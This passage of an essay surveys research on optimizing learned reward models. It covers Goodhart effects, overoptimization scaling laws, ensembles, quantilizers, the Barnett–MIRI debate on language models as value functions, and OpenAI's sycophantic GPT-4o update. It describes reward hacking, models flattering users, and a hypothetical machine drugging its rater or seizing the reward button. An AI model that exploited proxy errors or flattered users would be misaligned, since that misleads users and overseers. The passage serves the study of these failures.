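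Turner is right about what an agent wants, and this weakens any argument that moves directly from "the concept has errors" to "the agent will exploit them". But a process that wants nothing can also find a classifier's errors. Nguyen and colleagues produced the fooling images of 2015 by making random changes and keeping whatever scored highest. Training can similarly lead a machine to exploit errors without it ever setting out to fool anything. In actor-critic learning, a common method, one part of the system (the critic) scores what another part (the actor) does, and training shifts the actor towards higher scores. A commenter observed that if people stop correcting the critic while the actor goes on learning, the actor can drift towards whatever the critic wrongly rewards.

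The more plans a machine compares, the more it tends to overrate the one it picks. Suppose several plans are equally good, and the machine's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. If it picks the best-looking of three, it will overrate its choice by about 0.85 on average. With a thousand plans it will overrate its choice by about 3.2, and with a million by about 4.9. Turner accepts a small amount of this, as when someone chooses among three research topics while in a bad mood. He expects a sensible agent to consider a fairly ordinary range of plans, so that its mistakes stay modest. But the agent he sketches samples five changes to its current plan, adopts one that it predicts will lead to more diamonds, and repeats until it can find no further improvement. This is much gentler than gradient ascent, but it still moves the agent step by step toward plans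 it rates more highly.

Critics of Turner's essays made the same point. One wrote that very few plans can achieve something very difficult, however a machine thinks, so anyone proposing a design has to explain why its plans would be selected for good results and not for something else. Another found Turner's arguments sensible for systems like ChatGPT, which mostly imitate people, but thought he was imagining far weaker optimization than the pessimists were. A third noted that a scoring method that averages over a billion patterns can also survive the loss of a few parts, so robustness to small losses doesn't distinguish values from scores.

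Turner replies to arguments of this kind that pressure towards something doesn't guarantee that it will appear. Evolution would presumably have favoured wolves with built-in sniper rifles, but there are none, because selection can only work with variations that occur. In the animal-counting experiment, though, the exploit was easy to reach because the generator could already draw something like letters before anyone rewarded it for animals.

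## How much optimization can a slightly wrong target withstand?

A target can fail under optimization in several ways, some much more damaging than others. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four. Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), height helps in basketball, but a coach who drafts players on height alone will end up with some tall people who play badly. Extremal Goodhart happens when a very high score lies outside the range in which the proxy worked. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, grew to 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.

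In causal Goodhart, someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal, such as a teacher changing pupils' marks to improve them. Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with different aims. In a story from colonial India, which may not be true, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

Regressional Goodhart is unavoidable because every inexact measure contains some error, but it is fairly mild, since tall applicants are still better at basketball on average than short ones. *Embedded Agency* describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply. Much of the dispute about learned values depends on whether their errors behave like ordinary noise or, as with Wadlow's height, make the measure fail at extreme values.

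### True value plus error

Suppose a language model writes answers to a question and a reward model scores them. Each answer's score is U = V + X, where V is the answer's true value and X is the reward model's error. A simple way to optimize the score is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

Under best-of-n, an answer that outscores a fraction F of all answers is n × F^(n−1) times as likely to come out as under ordinary sampling. Averaging the natural logarithm of that factor over the chosen answers gives the KL divergence from ordinary sampling, which is log n − (n−1)/n. This is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and only 12.8 for n = 1,000,000.

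Suppose that V and X are independent and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 10 answers then has an expected true value of 1.1, rising to 1.8 for 100 answers, 2.3 for 1,000 and 3.4 for a million. Its score is on average twice its true value, because half of the score's variance is error, but selecting from more answers always raises the expected true value. Even if the error had nine times the variance of the true value, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers would have an expected true value of 1.0. More selection would raise it further, so a target can be very inaccurate in this way without ever becoming dangerous to optimize.

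This result depends on the tail of the error distribution, that is, on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. The table covers a different case, in which half of all answers are good (V = 1), half are bad (V = 0), and someone keeps only the answers with the highest scores. For three kinds of error, it shows the share of kept answers that are good. The normal error has a standard deviation of 1, the exponential error exceeds x with probability e^−x, and the power-law error exceeds x with probability 1/x² (for x above 1).

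| Answers kept | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Top 1 in 10 | 87% | 73% | 65% |
| Top 1 in 100 | 95% | 73% | 55% |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 97% | 73% | 52% |
| Top 1 in a million | 99.5% | 73% | 50% |

With a normal error, an error above 5 is about 110 times rarer than one above 4, so a good answer's extra point is a huge advantage among the highest scores. With the power-law error, answers in the top millionth have errors of about 1,000 or more, so one extra point makes almost no difference. Discarding only the lowest-scoring three-eighths of answers still raises the share of good ones to 80%, but further selection gradually erases the whole gain.

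Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of the last column. They consider options that score above a threshold t, and show that as t rises, the expected true value of these options falls back to the ordinary average if four conditions hold:

1. V and X are independent.
2. V has a finite mean.
3. X is subexponential, which roughly means that when two errors add up to something huge, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it.
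4. V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X. For some power p greater than 1, t^p times the chance that V exceeds t becomes negligible compared with the chance that X exceeds t.

They also prove that expected true value instead rises without limit if V and X are independent, V has a finite mean but no upper limit, and the chance of an error above t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance of one above t as t grows.

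In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) separately prove that the outcome of optimizing a measure depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between the goal and the measure. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimizing the measure is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. The power-law column is a weak case, since even extreme selection leaves the answers no worse than random ones. It would be a strong case if the answers with enormous errors also tended to be worse than average.

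### When a KL limit doesn't help

*Catastrophic Goodhart* examines the KL penalty in RLHF, which discourages a model's policy (its way of choosing outputs) from moving far from the original policy. Suppose that, under the original policy, the score has a finite mean and a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of a score above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target on average and stays within the limit. If the heavy tail comes from the error and the true value has a light tail, the true value under such policies approaches a level no higher than under the original policy.

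For example, suppose scores exceed x with probability 1/x². A model that scores above 1,000 on one answer in 100, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 20 at a KL of 0.08. If it instead scores above a million on one answer in 100,000, its average rises by the same amount at a KL of 0.00015. With normally distributed scores and a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 20 would require a KL of at least 200.

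The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both the score and the KL, which might also raise the true value. They are more worried about a fixed cap on KL, because the way to gain the most score for a given KL is to make rare exploits more severe. A reward with an upper limit prevents the problem, but it can also remove useful incentives. If a trading program's recorded profits stop at some maximum, it gets no extra reward for gains above that, and if its recorded losses are limited too, ruin is penalized no more than a loss at the limit.

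Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They then used a gradient-guided search to find text that the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, scored as highly as possible. The best result scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for a chat model's normal answers, but the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to produce it. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by about 0.02. A stronger search might find something worse, but this is some evidence that the catastrophic case doesn't apply to reward models of this kind.

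Light tails are still not enough for safety, because the errors may depend on the true value. In one of their examples, V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the score is exactly right for any answer more than one standard deviation from average. For the rest, the mediocre answers, the score has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. At every level of quality, the score is right on average and its error has a light tail. But an answer truly worth more than 6 appears about once in a billion tries, while a mediocre answer scores above 6 about once in a thousand, so very strong selection returns mediocre answers.

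### Measuring the rise and fall

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies how optimizing against a reward model affects true value. Measuring this directly would have required far too many human judgements, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized answers against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

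The gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. If d is the square root of the KL, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

- For best-of-n: d(α − βd).
- For reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

Here α mostly reflects how well the proxy works at first, and β how quickly optimization undermines it. The reinforcement learning formula does not hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

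Setting the slope to zero gives a peak for best-of-n at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β), and a peak for reinforcement learning at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of β times that distance. The gain from best-of-n falls back to zero at twice its peak distance, or four times the KL. The gain from reinforcement learning falls back to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL.

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at a KL of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 answers, and the gain is 1.25. Halving β doubles the gain and moves the peak to a KL of 25, which would take about 200 billion answers. So a moderately more robust proxy can withstand far more best-of-n selection. Reinforcement learning can reach a much higher KL, but KL is a poor way to compare the two methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL for the same improvement,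 and that the methods looked more alike when compared by proxy score.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted new results well up to n = 60,000. β fell smoothly as reward models grew. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, though without a clear pattern. The researchers compared only two language model sizes, which is too few to establish a trend. The model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL as the one with 1.2 billion, although a larger model might have been expected to exploit the proxy faster. It gained less, since it started from better answers.

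One riddle in the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100, the highest proxy score went to an answer about tornadoes, which scored nearly four times as high as the sponge on the proxy but had a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it went to an answer about potholes, whose gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's, so the gold judge was evidently not perfect either.

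Independent normal noise can't explain the fall, because with that kind of error the true value always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimization then produces answers so long that the rule no longer holds. Kwa and colleagues give a compatible explanation, that answers with large errors tend to have features people dislike.

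This is good evidence that optimizing for a learned target can improve results for a while and then make them worse. It is weaker evidence about Yudkowsky's worst cases. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want, and that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They warn that the curves may not hold for systems that can.

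### What later work changed

Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, but too much optimization still makes the answers worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods when GPT-4's judgements of the answers replaced the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the evidence for the exact formula is weaker than the evidence for the overall shape. Correcting for the length of answers didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern across alignment methods and model sizes.

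In the main revision to Gao's results, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) argue that the achievable gain depends on the amount of training data as well as on KL. It grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used in training and K is the KL limit. When K is small, the gain grows with the square root of KL, as in the early part of Gao's curves. Once K passes about log M, the achievable gain stops growing, and more optimization risks exploiting errors. Ignoring constants, this happens at a KL of about 7 with 1,000 comparisons and about 14 with a million.

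If this is right, extra data improves robustness very slowly. Doubling the achievable gain requires quadrupling the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need 1,000^4, or a trillion.

Their proof treats the values of different answers as independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. A learner like that couldn't generalize at all, but Grace's argument from faces depends on machines generalizing well, so the experiment is more persuasive than the proof. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with up to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold judge, then selected among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M.

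Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment with the smallest model doesn't clearly distinguish the two logarithmic curves, though tests on the larger models favoured the square root. Gains slow severely on either curve. The preferences were a machine judge's, and the researchers only selected or reweighted existing answers, without training a policy. People's preferences about much stranger options could be easier or harder to learn.

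### Why a good test score isn't enough

Developers usually test a reward model on fresh examples of the same kind as its training data. This measures its average error, and a low average can hide a very large error on a rare case. Lukas Fluri and colleagues examine this problem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, subtitled "Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret". Regret is how much worse the optimized policy is than the best one available.

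Suppose true values lie between 0 and 1, and the reward model's average error is only 0.001. If one kind of answer makes up 1 in 100,000 of the data, the model could overrate it by 100 and score everything else correctly, since 100/100,000 = 0.001. A policy that maximizes the score would give that kind of answer every time, even if it is worthless.

Reducing the average error helps. To be sure that the error on this kind of answer is below 1, a developer needs an average error below 1/100,000. But for any average error above zero, a sufficiently rare kind of answer could have an error large enough to mislead the optimizer. In the earlier discussion of fragile value, optimizing a target within ε of the truth for every outcome could lose at most 2ε of value. An ordinary test doesn't establish that the error is within ε for every outcome, because it gives little weight to outcomes that are rare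 in the data.

Real reward models differ in ways their tests don't detect. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of each size for each of three tasks. Each set of 25 came from five pretraining runs, each fine-tuned five times. Within a set, the models used the same data and differed only in the random choices made during training. Their accuracy on ordinary test data was nearly identical, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the tasks.

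Some of this disagreement must be harmless, because several of the 16 answers may have been about equally good. More worryingly, models with different pretraining scored the chosen answers much lower than the model that had chosen them did. The gap persisted in larger models. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy on one model's scores, the reward models also agreed less about the policy's new answers. A target's accuracy before optimization is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform afterwards.

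### Stopping early and staying close

The obvious remedy is to stop training near the peak in true value, but the developer has to know where that is. The proxy score keeps rising after the true value starts to fall, so someone has to keep judging the answers independently during training. Using a second reward model would be cheaper, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that a model with the same pretraining tends to overrate the same answers, so the second model's scores may not show the decline in time. Stopping early also gives up anything that only stronger optimization could find.

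With a KL penalty, training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL, where β now stands for the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to:

prior × exp(reward/β)

The prior is the answer's probability under the original model. This policy is the best one because the training objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the chosen policy and this one, which reaches its minimum of zero when the two are the same. The Outcome Pump reweighted its prior in much the same way.

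The penalty gives only logarithmic protection against rare mistakes. If an answer is ten times less likely under the original model, 2.3β more reward offsets the difference. Suppose the worthless answer that scores 100 has a prior of 1 in 100,000, and ordinary answers score between 0 and 1. The policy then gives the worthless answer about 0.1% of the time at β = 20, about 17% at β = 10, and almost always at β = 5. How strong the penalty must be depends on the size of the largest error, which the developer doesn't know.

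In Gao's experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. At any given KL, policies trained with the penalty had higher proxy scores but not measurably higher gold scores. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) found that a penalty could eliminate the decline with a single reward model, but the penalty had to be strong (0.2 in the paper's units) and noticeably reduced the final gold score.

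### Several judges and fresh labels

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. The developer can average their scores, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty when the scores differ. If one model wrongly gives a tornado answer a high score and four others don't, taking the lowest score keeps that mistake from raising the final score.

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models against a gold judge. In some runs they mislabeled a quarter of the comparisons, since human raters often disagree about that much. With best-of-n up to 12,500 answers, taking the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing disagreement prevented any visible decline in the gold score. Simple averaging still led to a decline when labels were wrong. Ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with the mislabeled ones. In reinforcement learning,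 taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 removed it with no notable loss of performance. A single model needed a penalty twenty times as strong.

Training the five models takes only modest extra compute if they share their pretraining, because only the fine-tuning has to be repeated. But such models also share many mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked better when each model was pretrained separately, which takes much more compute. Even these ensembles didn't eliminate reward hacking, because all their models had similar biases. Training for factual accuracy still produced summaries that were too short, training for summary quality produced wordy ones, and training for helpfulness led assistants to overuse stock formats.

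*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise treats shared failures as a limit on what an ensemble can do, and examines when averaging helps. If each model's error has the same variance and any two errors have correlation c, averaging k models leaves a fraction c + (1 − c)/k of the variance. With c = 0.5, five models leave 60% and infinitely many leave 50%. If people share a mistake and every model learns it from them, adding models does not reduce the resulting error.

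Collecting new human labels addresses the problem more directly. The developer optimizes for a while, asks people to judge the new answers, trains a new reward model on their judgements and continues. Answers that were rare in the original data become common in the new data, so a large error on them is more likely to be noticed.

Gao and colleagues calculated that, in reinforcement learning, dividing a total distance d into k rounds would add βd log k to the gold score if α and β stay the same and the distances from each round add up. At the distance where a single round would have peaked, three rounds would roughly double the gain and ten would multiply it by 3.3. These figures are predictions from simplifying assumptions, not measurements, and the formula can't hold for unlimited k. Each doubling of k adds only the same fixed amount, and every round needs more human work.

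Relabeling also depends on people seeing what is wrong with the new answers. It should work well for an answer about tornadoes, but in Jenner and Treutlein's example of hacked sensors, people would approve of the false readings in every round. And if the first serious mistake is irreversible, people won't be able to label it for the next round.

### Choosing from the top of the ordinary range

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximizers. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those competent people would take, ranks them by the proxy, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.001, it picks from the top thousandth, and its KL divergence from ordinary behaviour is log(1/q), or about 6.9 nats.

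A quantilizer makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as before, no matter how the proxy is wrong. If one ordinary action in a billion is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 chooses a disastrous one at most once in a million times, even if the proxy gives disasters the highest scores. Best-of-n has a similar limit, because it makes no answer more than n times as likely. A KL penalty gives no such guarantee unless the reward has known limits, because it scales each answer's probability by exp(reward/β), and an error in the reward model can make that factor very large.

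The guarantee limits harm but doesn't ensure a benefit. The table of good and bad answers also describes quantilizers, because each row keeps a top fraction of ordinary answers. With a normal error, a quantilizer at one in 1,000 gives a good answer 97% of the time. With the power-law error, it does so only 52% of the time, which is only slightly better than picking at random.

A quantilizer also needs the ordinary actions it samples from to be safe. If one ordinary action in 10,000 is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 could choose a disastrous action up to one time in ten. The chance of at least one disaster grows with the number of decisions, as with the rare failures of a face generator.

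Quantilizing hampers ambitious tasks most, as a gentle setting did with the Outcome Pump. If only one ordinary plan in a trillion would cure a disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 finds a cure at most once in a billion attempts. Making q small enough for the quantilizer to find one reliably would remove the protection against equally rare disasters.

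## Can a language model serve as the statement of human values?

The reward models in these experiments learned human preferences from at most a few hundred thousand comparisons. A large language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, and anyone can ask it in plain English whether an outcome would be good. In October 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that this had made part of MIRI's problem much easier than MIRI had expected.

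### Barnett's argument

Barnett's argument concerns value specification, not whether a superintelligence would understand people. It runs roughly as follows:

1. MIRI's researchers thought an explicit value function would be hard to obtain, mainly because human values are complex.
2. GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to ethical questions, and it generally does what a user means even when the literal words suggest something else.
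3. It gives these judgements openly, in a form that people can read and use.
4. Later models that also handle images and other media will soon tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do.
5. So people will soon have an adequate value function, and MIRI should conclude that alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want) is easier than it thought.

He uses "adequate" to mean "about as good as humans". He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, and he treats getting a machine to maximize the function as a separate, unsolved problem.

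One participant in the discussion summed up Barnett's answer to complexity as a very short piece of code that calls GPT and asks it what is good, and Barnett accepted the summary. The question "Would a thoughtful person be glad of this outcome?" is 50 characters long, or 400 bits. The rest of the information is in the model, which takes up 1.6 trillion bits if it has 100 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, but nobody had to work out those bits by hand. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, a program that computes human values may have to be long if it starts from nothing, but it can be short if it is allowed to call the model.

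### What had MIRI said?

Barnett's best-known evidence is a 2017 talk by Nate Soares. Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps fetching water until the workshop floods. He called it a "pretty realistic" fictional depiction of AI. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cares about. Soares also distinguished choosing the objective from getting a machine to maximize it, and said that both needed critical work.

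Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in a 2016 talk. He asked why anyone should expect alignment to be hard, and answered with a story about programmers who give a machine the wrong utility function. In a paper that year, Soares wrote that safely extracting someone's preferences from a model of that person would not be easy.

An article on Arbital, a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, gives Barnett's argument more support. It concerns AIs built for limited tasks, which wouldn't need a complete account of human values, just enough knowledge to, for example, cure cancer without killing the patients. The article suggests that limiting the task might reduce the difficulty from impossible to merely insane. So people around MIRI expected even a fairly modest specification to be difficult.

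Soares replied that Barnett had misunderstood him. Soares had warned in the abstract of his 2016 paper that a machine clever enough to understand its designers' intentions wouldn't necessarily act on them. Another reply on MIRI's behalf was that the cauldron story was about how hard it is to express even a small task as a ranking of world states that is safe to maximize, and never about a broom that misunderstands the word "fill". Suppose the broom's score is the probability that the cauldron is full, and one trip makes that 99.9%. More water might make it 99.99%, and nothing in the score gives the broom a reason to stop.

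This reply only partly succeeds. If someone asked GPT-4 to compare a dry workshop with a flooded one, each containing a full cauldron, it would surely rate the dry one as better, so it can supply the considerations that Mickey left out. The story would have been a poor choice of example if MIRI had been worried only about a machine's motives. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, said in the discussion that in retrospect MIRI should have been more explicit about inner alignment, which means getting a system to adopt the objective its designers chose.

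The texts mostly support Barnett on the history. MIRI's writers did treat specifying values as a real difficulty, separate from getting a machine to pursue them. The texts give less support to his standard. Barnett asks both for a function that reflects ordinary human judgement and for one that a machine could safely optimize, and GPT-4 is much better evidence of progress on the first. In another Arbital article, which Barnett quotes, the requirement is a function that gives our true notion of value "in all its glory", which sounds like far more than ordinary judgement.

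His best evidence for the lower standard is *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, in which Yudkowsky writes about a description of all the judgements that "you would make". The user in its burning-building story is an ordinary person with no special insight into ethics.

### A friend on the phone

Bensinger's main objection was that ordinary human judgement was available all along. A programmer could have written a few lines of code that dial a random number and ask whoever answers what is good. Nobody thinks this would solve a major part of alignment, even if the call went to a moral philosopher. So anyone who considers GPT-4 a breakthrough has to explain what it adds to being able to phone a person.

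Other participants' explanation was that a person on the phone doesn't know the context, couldn't take it all in, and thinks far more slowly than the machine asking for advice. They said a language model can read a long plan and comment on every step, and engineers can build it into the system that makes the plans.

Language models make judgements much faster than people do, which matters a great deal for training. If a training run needs a million judgements and each takes a person two minutes, the work would take about 33,000 hours, or nearly 17 years full-time. A model can do it in a day or so, and developers now rely heavily on this speed.

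But judgements that take little effort to obtain are also easy to attack. The friend on the phone would soon become suspicious of a caller who kept ringing with slightly different versions of the same plan. A fixed model has no memory of previous calls, so an optimizer can keep trying versions until the model wrongly approves one.

Soares objected that the hard part of specifying values is singling out concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for", not working out that you should call 911 when Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. Answering ethical dilemmas as well as a person does, he argued, can't establish such concepts. Barnett thought this underestimated GPT-4, which he found able to recognize many finer points of morality. He also asked who could single out such concepts if ordinary people couldn't.

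Soares answered that people can't describe a good future to a machine directly, but that sufficiently careful people could do it by indirection, pointing the machine at a process for working out what a good future is, such as their own careful reflection. He said that learning values wouldn't be all that hard if indirection worked. He worried about pointing a superintelligence at a language model's imitation of human reflection, because small flaws in the imitation's reasoning could compound. For instance, if each step in a long argument kept 99% of what mattered, a hundred steps would keep only 37%.

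Barnett asked MIRI's side for something specific that people can do but models still won't be able to by, say, 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text written before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect it to come up with indirection on its own, though he admitted that the test was only loosely related to the ability he cared about. Very few people in 1990 would have passed it either, so a failure wouldn't show that the model had worse judgement than an ordinary person.

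### Two meanings of "human values"

One commenter on the exchange thought Barnett and MIRI meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant what you learn by asking people what they value and what they would do in various situations. MIRI meant roughly what people would want if they knew more and reflected much better, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. You can learn the first kind by asking GPT-4 or a stranger. Working out the second kind would require new moral ideas, which the commenter thought were about as hard to produce as new science. He also doubted that the second definition was coherent.

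The two meanings can give very different results. In 1750, an accurate model of ordinary European judgement would have approved of slavery in many cases, and by the first meaning it would have been an excellent statement of human values. Yudkowsky's 2008 argument about borderline cases is related, because he thought people would have to debate many of them before they could say which were good.

Barnett replied that he had always taken extrapolated volition as something to hope for if everything else went well, not as the minimum for survival. This reading is fair, because Yudkowsky has written that when he calls alignment lethally difficult, he is asking only for a machine that almost certainly won't kill everyone, not one with exactly human values.

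MIRI's defenders disagreed about how good an AI's moral judgement must be. One thought that it must be much better than people's, and that a moral and intelligent person with godlike power would probably destroy the world despite good intentions. Another said that the machine wouldn't have to solve any new moral problems. He would be satisfied with a machine that built the equipment for copying human brains into computers and then shut itself down. He worried that even this goal takes a lot of information to specify, and that nobody can safely produce examples of a superintelligence refraining from destroying the world.

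Barnett's argument is strongest for limited tasks, such as booking flights or running a laboratory, which mostly require everyday judgement. It is weakest for a machine that would settle the long-run future by itself, because any moral mistake that people now share would then become permanent.

### The note of May 2024

In a note added to his 2007 essay in May 2024, Yudkowsky writes that the complexity of human values matters within a larger argument because it affects how much a superintelligence's goals must include, not what the superintelligence could understand.

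Barnett suspected that the note was about him and replied underneath. He claimed that a readable and reliable value function would make a hard problem easier, because people would have to get a machine to care about "this function", which can be referred to briefly, instead of something very complicated.

Yudkowsky answered that even a perfect black box for scoring outcomes wouldn't change how much has to end up inside the machine. He also argued that nobody can connect a function directly to an AI, because the function has to exist physically somewhere. If it is a person pressing a button, the machine can experiment and find that drugging the person or building a robot to seize the button also works.

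Barnett was more hopeful. He thought supervisors could usually stay in control, because checking an answer tends to be easier than producing one and people can use simpler tools to help them check. He also said he objected to how people had used the parable for years to argue that specifying human wishes is very hard, not to the parable itself.

Yudkowsky is right that language models don't change the essay's literal point. A crude physical condition such as distance from a building is as bad a wish as it was in 2007. Barnett is right that the larger argument also assumed that people would struggle to supply all the complicated content, and language models have weakened that assumption a lot. The objection about the button is good, but it has little to do with complexity, because a faulty diamond counter could mislead a machine whose only goal was diamonds in the same way. Yudkowsky's reply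 also depends on his distinction between predicting a preference and having it, which raises separate questions about motives.

### How good are the judgements?

Language models do very well on everyday cases in American English. Dillion, Tandon, Gu and Gray (2023), in *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?*, had GPT-3.5 rate 464 moral scenarios that people had already rated, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with the people's average. Dillion, Mondal, Tandon and Gray (2025), in *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*, asked GPT-4o for advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the columnist's.

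These results support Barnett's claim about ordinary judgement, at least where American readers are the standard. But a high correlation with an average can hide large errors on a few unusual scenarios. The second study also measured how advice looks to readers, and a model trained by RLHF to please readers ought to do well on that.

Language models' moral judgements are less stable than a value function would need to be. In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared several models with a sample of Americans. The models preferred inaction to action more strongly than the people did. Most also tended to answer "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded a question so that "yes" meant the opposite choice.

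A model's verdict can also depend on who is asking. In *ELEPHANT* (2025), Cheng, Yu, Lee and colleagues gave 11 models moral conflicts told from each side. In 48% of cases, the models told each party that they were not in the wrong. Verdicts that assign incompatible values to the same event can't be used to rank outcomes.

A language model's answers also resemble those of some cultures more than others. *Which Humans?* (Atari and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT's answers to psychological surveys with answers from people in many countries. The further a country's culture was from that of the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled those of its people, with a correlation of −0.70. Newer models may be better at following a stated cultural viewpoint, but somebody still has to decide whose viewpoint to ask for.

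A person who wants honest advice can avoid many of these problems by asking the question several ways. An optimizer has an incentive to exploit them instead, because it can raise a plan's score without improving the plan by trying many wordings and keeping the one that scores highest.

### Writing the values down

Developers have also gone back to writing values down, though in a very different way from the Open-Source Wish Project. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution of more than 20,000 words for its model Claude. It contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, but most of it explains what Anthropic wants Claude to care about and why, and leaves Claude to judge how to weigh those things. Anthropic uses the constitution in training, and Claude helps write training examples based on it and rank possible answers by how well they follow it.

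The document is roughly a million bits long, more than the tens of thousands of bits that Yudkowsky guessed a machine's preferences might need, but it doesn't try to be complete. Anthropic writes that by words such as "good" and "ethical" it generally means whatever people ordinarily mean by them. That instruction would be useless to the Outcome Pump. It works for Claude, as far as it does, because Claude had learned the ordinary meanings before it saw the document. This is close to what Barnett had in mind, and it is a change from 2007, when machines had not learned the meanings that such an instruction relies on.

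The constitution still needs a judge. If a model ranks answers by how well they fit the document, and training favours the highest-ranked answers, the ranking becomes a proxy like any other.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. Within days, users were posting examples of it flattering them and encouraging obviously bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and explained the episode in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*.

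According to the second post, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that several changes, each of which had looked helpful separately, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Results on its standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery and released the update.

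Soares recalled that Yudkowsky used to describe a similar case, in which a machine is unsure whether its goal is what people value or what they give a thumbs-up to. It could settle the question by building something that only looks good and seeing whether people reward it. At OpenAI, training made the model's answers more like those that users had approved of, without any such deliberate test by the model.

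The damage was limited, and OpenAI reversed the change in a few days, as should happen when stakes are low. The episode is strong evidence against using quick human approval as a target, but weaker evidence against Barnett's view, because the new reward came from users' reactions and not from a language model's careful evaluation. A good model would quite possibly have classified the replies as flattering if OpenAI had asked it to check.

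### Judges that accept a blank answer

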